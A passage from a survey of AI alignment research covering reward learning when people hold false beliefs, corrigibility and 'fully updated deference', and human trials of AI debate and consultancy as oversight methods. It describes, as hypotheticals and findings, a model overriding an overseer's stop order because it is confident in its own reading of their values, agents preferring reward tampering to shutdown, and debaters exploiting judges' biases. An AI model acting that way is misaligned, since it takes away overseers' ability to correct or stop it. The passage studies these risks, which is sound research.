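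The cumulative-advantage account goes wrong because, like the first model at the doors, it assumes that the person's beliefs are correct. The bootstrapped account fits both the reward function and the person's estimate of how much reward will follow from each final position, so the false belief is captured in the estimate and does not distort the reward function.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that any reward function found in this way expresses the person's real preferences over complete futures, even if the person's beliefs are false. The theorem assumes that some reward function can express those preferences, and that the person judges every clip against one consistent picture of how the future unfolds, in which the starting point makes no difference in the long run. In simulations, their method recovered the reward function from choices based on false beliefs.

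Comparing two clips that end in the same place shows why this is possible. The person expects the same things to happen after both clips, so those expectations cancel out and only the events in the clips affect the preference. If one clip passes through a garden and the other through a car park before both end in the same lobby, a preference for the first is evidence that the person likes gardens, whatever they believe about the doors. Requests for "left" or "right" never provide this comparison.

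The partial-return account is common in practice, but it can be harmful when people do look ahead. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that if each clip is a single step, the learned reward function can measure what people expect to follow from a position instead of how good the position itself is. They prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous in a simple world with three states.

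Their example can be restated with a popular garden. A visit has a value of 100, but the next chance to queue comes only after about 100 days, and each day in the queue has a value of −1. People in the queue expect to reach the garden soon, so the learned reward function mistakenly gives a day of queueing a value of 5. Under that function, visiting the garden whenever possible yields about 1 a day, while queueing forever yields 5. A model that maximises the learned reward would keep the person in the queue, where the true value of each day is −1. The mistake matters this much only because a person can stay in the queue indefinitely but can visit the garden only about once every 100 days.

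### When no reward function suits both pictures of the world

People sometimes write a reward function themselves and check it against their own beliefs about the world. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) prove in *Expectation Alignment* that there may be no reward function that the person would accept and that would also lead the model to do what the person wants.

In their proof, a model can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the person is mistaken about which is which. The person will accept only a reward function that favours the switch they believe is safe. Although the model correctly predicts what each switch does, following that reward function would lead it to the unsafe state, and the person would reject a reward function that led it to the safe one.

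The example relies on the technical choice to attach rewards to actions. The model takes no action after it reaches an end state, so nobody can reward it for being there. If they could, "reach the safe state" would suit both sets of beliefs. The theorem is therefore better read as a warning about instructions that name a means, such as "press the left switch", when the person cares about the result, than as proof that people with false beliefs can never specify what they want.

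Mechergui and Sreedharan propose a similar remedy. The model infers which states the person expects it to reach or avoid, and how often, then looks for a plan that meets those expectations in the world as the model understands it. It should also recognise when no such plan exists. Their algorithm uses the reward function as a clue to the person's expectations and asks the person questions to narrow them down.

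### Modelling what the evaluator believes

The clip comparisons work only if the person can tell what happened in the clip, and an evaluator may misjudge that too. In an early experiment, people watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what the evaluator believes happened. An AI with an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs can then treat the praise as praise for holding the ball.

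They describe behaviour by a list of features, each with a strength, and assume that the evaluator attaches a weight to each feature. The evaluator's rating is

rating = sum over features of (strength the evaluator believes is present × weight)

while the true value uses the strengths that are actually present:

true value = sum over features of (actual strength × weight)

The weights are the same in both, so a model given the evaluator's beliefs can try to work out the weights from the ratings and then apply them to what really happened.

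A simplified version of their coding example has three features: the code works, it is simple, and it has a security vulnerability.

| Code sample | What the evaluator believes | What is true | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works, has a vulnerability | 3 |
| B | Works, simple | Works, simple | 4 |
| C | Works, has a vulnerability | Works, has a vulnerability | −2 |

With only samples A and B, the model can infer that the evaluator values working code at 3 and simplicity at 1. The weight on vulnerabilities could be anything, because the evaluator never thought one was present. Even a reward function that gave 10 points for each vulnerability would fit the ratings perfectly. Sample C fixes the weight at −5. The model can then correct the rating of sample A from 3 to −2, although the evaluator still has not noticed anything wrong with it.

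Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. Suppose the model knows how the evaluator forms beliefs. The ambiguity then disappears if every feature combination that can really occur can be produced by adding and subtracting combinations the evaluator believes they have seen. The evaluator must recognise each important feature in some samples, but can be wrong about others. If they could never recognise a vulnerability, the model could not learn from these ratings what they thought of one. Prior knowledge about the weights can make up for missing samples.

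The obvious weakness is that nobody has a list of the features an evaluator uses, let alone a record of what they believed about each sample. Lang and Forré show that the model can use a richer list instead, if that list can represent every combination of values and ratings that the evaluator's own list allows. But the richer list may leave more ambiguity. With 10,000 features that vary independently, fixing all the weights takes at least 10,000 suitably different ratings, unless prior knowledge narrows down the possible weights. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model, but this is a proposal for future experiments.

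### Fully updated deference

In all of these methods, the model listens to people because it can learn from them. So once it has learned everything it expects to learn about a person's values, that person's corrections no longer give it a reason to change course. AI safety researchers call this problem "fully updated deference."

The earlier example of the plan worth 10 or −10 shows when this happens. Suppose the overseer decides wrongly 5% of the time, so an order to stop is 19 times as probable if the plan is bad. A model that was 60% sure the plan was good drops to 7% after the order and stops. A model that was 99.9% sure drops only to 98%, so by its own estimate it should go ahead. The dividing line is at 95%, where the model's initial confidence equals the overseer's accuracy.

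If a model is justifiably confident about its overseer's values, ignoring an order that conflicts with them does more good than harm on average. Ignoring the order becomes dangerous when the model's prior omits the overseer's true values. Suppose a model considers only two possibilities, that its overseer wants fast releases or few crashes. The overseer does want few crashes but cares even more about users' privacy. Earlier choices never involved privacy, so the model has become almost certain that the overseer wants few crashes. It plans to prevent them by recording everything that users type, and the overseer orders it to stop. Under either hypothesis, the overseer would have no reason to object to the recording, so the model treats the order as one of the overseer's occasional mistakes.

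*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives scenarios in which errors in the reward functions a model considers remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. The model has this incentive only if the command gives it information about which actions are valuable, and the command may not give a misspecified model that information.

Shared evidence can weaken a model's reasons to obey its overseer. One good reason to obey is that the overseer may have information the model lacks. That reason disappears if both have the same log and the model judges its own interpretation to be more accurate. A lasting disagreement about the facts has a similar effect, because the model will attribute the overseer's orders to a belief it judges false.

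One reply is that the model should keep some probability for values it has not considered. This helps if the model can also detect when its hypotheses fit badly. Suppose it expects an overseer to stop 5 good plans in 100 by mistake, and the overseer stops 20. The chance of that many independent mistakes is less than one in a million, so the model should lower its confidence in its account of the overseer's values. However, this would not protect anyone from the model's first serious mistake, and assigning probability to unknown values does not tell the model what to do. Its developers would have to supply a cautious default, such as stopping when told to.

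Another reply is to stop relying on uncertainty for safety. *AGI Safety Literature Review* says developers can instead adjust the reward so that the model gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown, or build the model to plan as if nobody will ever shut it down. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, a system might depend on one small, verified component working correctly, rather than on an entire prior and set of reward functions being correct. He also describes difficulties with simple ways of doing this.

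Any agent that simply maximises expected reward probably needs a separate safeguard. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a "no-go" result for such agents ("corrigible" means open to correction). In its set-up, an agent that shuts down earns nothing from then on, while one that tampers with the reward signal earns more than twice the largest ordinary reward at every later step. Better information about the world would not by itself make such an agent prefer to shut down.

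### Evidence that could identify a person's values

The simplest way to settle the case of the two doors is to ask the person what they think is behind each one. If they say the garden is on the left, their requests for "left" are evidence that they like gardens. The model must assume the answer is honest. This is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, but it is usually safe.

The model can also correct the belief and see whether the choice changes. It opens both doors, lets the person look, and asks again. A request for "right" is then nine times as probable from someone who likes gardens as from someone who doesn't. The model in the last column of the earlier table, which stayed at a 20% probability that the person likes gardens, would move to 69% after one such request and 95% after two. When an overseer is judging software, the model can similarly show them the vulnerability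 and ask for a new rating.

A person's other values are also evidence of what they want. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. A model that has already learned that he hates anchovies can infer the mistake. De Font-Reaulx argues that many of our values serve more basic ones. For example, someone may want a vaccination only because they want to avoid flu. A model that represents these connections can predict what people would want in situations where they have never made a choice, including unprecedented disasters.

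The connections also show which values depend on a factual belief. If someone wants a vaccination only to avoid flu, evidence that the vaccine does not work should make them stop wanting it. An overseer who wants to delay a release could therefore tell the model why, and what evidence would change their mind.

Identifying a person's values doesn't settle whose beliefs the model should act on. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they falsely believe smoking is nearly harmless. In the two-door example, the person can look for themselves and will probably thank the model for opening the right door. But if an overseer has seen all the evidence and still believes that a software release is dangerous, a model that disagrees could share all the overseer's values and yet conclude that it should release the software. To the overseer, this model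 would look the same as one with the wrong values.

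## Can debate correct an overseer who starts with the wrong belief?

When an overseer has seen all the evidence and still wrongly believes that a release is dangerous, a model that defers to the overseer can at least argue its case. Whether argument can correct an overseer matters well beyond a single release. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) points out that such training relies on a person's ability to judge whether an answer is right. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge the work of models that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are.

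An overseer's wrong starting belief does more damage than carelessness. Suppose an overseer rates 1,000 reports about software fixes and gets 5% of the ratings wrong at random. The model gains nothing by learning these mistakes, because they follow no pattern. But if the overseer is convinced that one kind of fix never works, they will give a low rating to every honest report that such a fix works, and the model will learn to report that it failed. If no argument can change the overseer's mind, more ratings will only reinforce the error.

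Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge, who may be the overseer, decides which is right. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, because debaters who want to win will give that answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a proposed safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that depends on debate supplying a reward signal developers can trust.

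### How debate and consultancy work

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used a typical procedure in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The judge reads a claim, decides whether it is true, and rates their confidence from 0 to 100. In each of three rounds, one copy of GPT-4o argues that the claim is true and another argues that it is false, both citing reference sources. The judge can then question either copy or point out a problem. After the last round, the judge gives a final answer, a new confidence rating and a written reason.

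Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. Consultancy stands in for ordinary feedback, where a person hears only from the model they are rating. The researchers assign the consultant the correct answer half of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right half of the time.

Earlier trials often gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. This setup tests whether a debate can convey facts, but the judge starts with hardly any beliefs about the story to correct.

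### Judges with firm views on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had already made up their minds. They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half the judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. In 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, the judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Final lead of debate (points) |
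|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The paper's abstract presents 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics as improvements, but these are debate's leads over consultancy. The lead is larger among mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy, and the lead among sceptics could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

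The two groups also started with nearly the same accuracy, so a sceptical outlook did not make people much more likely to be wrong about a particular claim. Someone who rightly believes that masks work may still reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. A judge's first answer to a claim is therefore a better measure of whether they started with a wrong belief about it than their group is.

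By that measure, debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes. The reported counts imply that judges abandoned 45% of their wrong first answers after a debate and 46% after a consultancy. Debate did better overall because judges abandoned only 15% of their right answers, compared with 31% after consultancy. Among judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, debate corrected 33% and consultancy 42%, a difference that could be due to chance.

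The consultancy figures combine results from consultants who argued for the truth and consultants who argued for the falsehood. The truthful consultants led 75% of judges who had been wrong to change their answer, while the untruthful ones led 51% of judges who had been right to change theirs. A truthful consultant corrected judges much more often than a debate did, but a judge facing a single consultant could not tell whether it was truthful.

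For training, it also matters how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. The judge sided with consultants in 84% of sessions when they argued for the right answer and 63% when they argued for the wrong one. In debates, the right side won 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%. Arguing for the right answer therefore raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points in debate and 21 in consultancy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* proposes comparing oversight methods by a score of this kind, which measures how much a method favours truth-telling over deception.

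### Beliefs about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and larger trial, with 507 human judges in five experiments. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Each judge first chose between two general statements about a topic, and then between two specific ones. For example, the general statements about supersonic aircraft were that people have or have not built reliable ones. One specific statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The other was that it paid for research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

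The judges then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each writing up to 100 words per round. In the supersonic debate, one side cited Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976, while the other argued that a country cannot ban something that does not work.

The main debate result comes from 92 of the 507 judges, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Another 80 judges questioned a consultant instead. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

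The design differs from that of Rahman and colleagues in ways that affect the comparison. Each person judged one debate instead of several, so nothing they learned in one could influence the next. They read a finished transcript and could not question the debaters. Their views were also weaker, since few people have strong opinions about the history of supersonic aviation. Even so, the counts from the two trials show much the same pattern:

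| Trial and method | Wrong first answers that judges corrected | Right first answers that judges abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Judges who read a debate changed about a third of their wrong answers and a ninth of their right ones, so the arguments did move them towards the truth. Accuracy started below 50%, so guessing again would also have raised it, but guessing would have changed right and wrong answers at the same rate.

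After debate, most judges who began with the wrong general belief still answered the specific question incorrectly. Accuracy among these 45 judges rose from 20% to 44%, still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The increase was large, but the group was too small for it to be statistically significant on its own.

### Whether a correction carries over

Someone who learns that Concorde flew passengers should change their related beliefs, not just their view of one law. To test whether people do this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. After the supersonic debate, for example, they might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight.

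Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the new one. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carries over, because the final figure is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment. The evidence for this is weak. The result is not significantly better than guessing, and the difference between the two experiments could be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other. The questions before and after the debate also differed, so the second set may have been easier. Accuracy rose from 31% to 48% among people with the wrong general belief and fell from 73% to 71% among those with the right one.

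This uncertainty matters to an overseer because a debate that corrects one verdict but not the belief behind it would have to be repeated for every related verdict.

### Pooling several judges

After the experiments, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three human judges, each group having read the same debate. With more weight given to the votes of more confident members, the groups would have been right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest accuracy for human judges. With a simple majority vote, they would have been right 43.1% of the time before and 62.5% after.

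Most of that final accuracy follows from arithmetic. If three people are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right with probability

p² × (3 − 2p)

In the experiments that supplied these groups, about 59% of people were right after reading a debate, which by the formula makes a majority right 63% of the time. By the same formula, a majority is less accurate than its individual members when each is right less than half the time. If each member is right 44% of the time, a majority is right 41% of the time. In groups where most members had started with the wrong general belief, the majority was right 41.7% of the time, and weighting votes by confidence raised this only to 44.4%. Voting helps once a debate has persuaded most judges of the right answer, but a panel of overseers who start with the same wrong belief will mostly confirm it.

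After a debate, a judge's confidence partly indicated whether the judgment was right. Judges reported confidence of 85 or more in about 28% of judgments, and 75% of those were right, compared with 61% of all judgments in the same analysis. An overseer could therefore act on confident verdicts and investigate the rest. This depends on using debate, because consultancy raised judges' confidence without making them more accurate.

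### When the judge is a model

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like models to judge debates as well. The results so far conflict. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 views of their human judges. Its accuracy was 78.5% after debates whose debaters knew these details, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without these details and 70.1% for people.

Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

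The researchers also instructed models to hold either the right or the wrong general view. Reading the same debates polarized Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy on a related question rose from 89% to 96% when it was given the right view and fell from 15% to 6% when it was given the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct. When it was given the wrong view, its accuracy on the question under debate rose from 4% to 20%.

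These figures may be weak evidence about real beliefs. The prompt told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model that keeps its assigned view may be following the first half of that instruction. The models probably also knew most of the facts already, so the debate gave them little new information. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. They cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* for the similar finding that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

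### Trust in the model is a prior too

An overseer can start with a belief about the model as well as about the question. Most people who evaluate an advanced model expect it to be right more often than not, and this expectation affects how they read its arguments.

Consultancy trials make the consultant wrong half of the time, so judges can't rely on a model's usual accuracy. This makes debate look better by comparison. At the rates in the COVID-19 trial, consultancy would have matched debate's 70.1% accuracy if the consultant had been right about 70% of the time, assuming that judges responded in the same way. Many models are right more often than that on ordinary questions. The comparison is fairer when the concern is that a model might be trying to deceive its overseer, because its usual accuracy is then no guide to whether it is telling the truth.

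Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied the more ordinary case, in which people were told that a model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on three questions out of four. In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, before and after talking to a chatbot. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

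People's final answers were correct 71% of the time, less often than if they had accepted the model's answer every time. Reading both sides of the debate made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it made people more accurate when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

On average, people who had not read both sides multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 5, while people who had read both sides multiplied theirs by about 2.9. If they had known only that the model was right 75% of the time, they should have multiplied their odds by 3. The conversations gave them more evidence than that, so 3 is only a rough benchmark, but it suggests that people who heard one side trusted the model too much.

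In the second experiment, people had more time: 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched online for about 20 minutes. After the research they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This also happened in a group that earned $15 for every correct answer. A list of research questions written by the model did not help. Ten other people who researched the questions without a model's help did about as well, at 73%.

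People became more confident in the wrong answers after doing research, although their confidence should have fallen on average if the online evidence was informative and they read it correctly. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, in which people notice whatever supports the answer they already expect. The easily found sources may instead have been misleading on these questions, which might also be why the model got them wrong. Comparing the same questions with and without the model's answer in view would separate the two explanations, but ten people are too few for that.

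Recchia and colleagues warn of "implicit consultancy", in which a judge who hasn't seen the model's answer can still be influenced by trust in the model, because the judge may guess what it would say. An overseer who has to decide whether a powerful model is honest about its own goals may enter the debate already believing the model, because it is right about so much else. Hiding which debater argues for the model's own answer would help only if the overseer could not guess which one it was.

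### What else wins a debate

Debate will tend to correct a mistaken overseer if people find the truth easier to defend, but exploiting the overseer's biases can also help a debater win. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most debates, one side used a style of argument meant to exploit a common bias. This shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

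The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only dialogues in which the style had already swayed at least one model judge. But it could be larger if debaters were trained to find what works on a particular judge, which these were not. Only 30% of people correctly identified which side was using such a style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

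Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. However, they used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The stories in which it spoke second may have been harder to solve.

A debater's own beliefs may also matter. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, then had them argue both sides to a judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told the models' views, it rated the arguments against those views as clearer and more relevant.

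The researchers take the first result as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' views and favoured the side it already agreed with. The judge did choose the same side of a question in 78 to 86% of repeated trials, whoever was arguing. When the researchers told a model that its judge held the opposite view, the model often chose to argue for the judge's side instead of its own. A model that can choose its side may therefore reinforce an overseer's mistake, which is one reason to assign the sides.

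### Whether agreement follows the truth

The theorems on exchanging opinions assume that each party announces its opinion honestly, so they don't describe agreement reached through debate. A debater argues for its assigned side whatever it believes, so the judge can learn nothing from its confidence. The judge can learn only from facts they can check and objections the other side fails to answer.

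Further discussion among judges can bring them to agree without making them more accurate. When Carro and colleagues had people talk in small groups after a debate, accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Requiring panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of identical models, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, and discussion made the larger panels more accurate. However, the researchers also varied the judges' assigned backgrounds, so the mix of models may not be the reason.

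In all of these debates about facts, the researchers could look up the answer, so they knew who was right. They could not look up whether a new model is safe to release, and the answer may depend on hundreds of linked claims. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, studies debates in which the models break a hard problem into simpler ones that a person can judge. The human trials did not test this method. They also recorded the final answer right after the debate, so they cannot show whether a correction lasts. A person who under-reacts to evidence might need several debates on the same question, and these trials offered only one.

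The debaters in these trials also did not learn from winning or losing. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that did train debaters. In one, training against a weaker model judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback.

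Debate carries a further risk when the model has the wrong belief. If both debaters are copies of one model, they have the same prior, so the copy assigned the true answer has to argue against its own belief and may not have the best evidence for its side. The better-prepared opponent could then talk the overseer out of a correct belief. Using a different developer's model for one of the debaters would reduce this risk, unless both models had learned the same mistake from similar training text.
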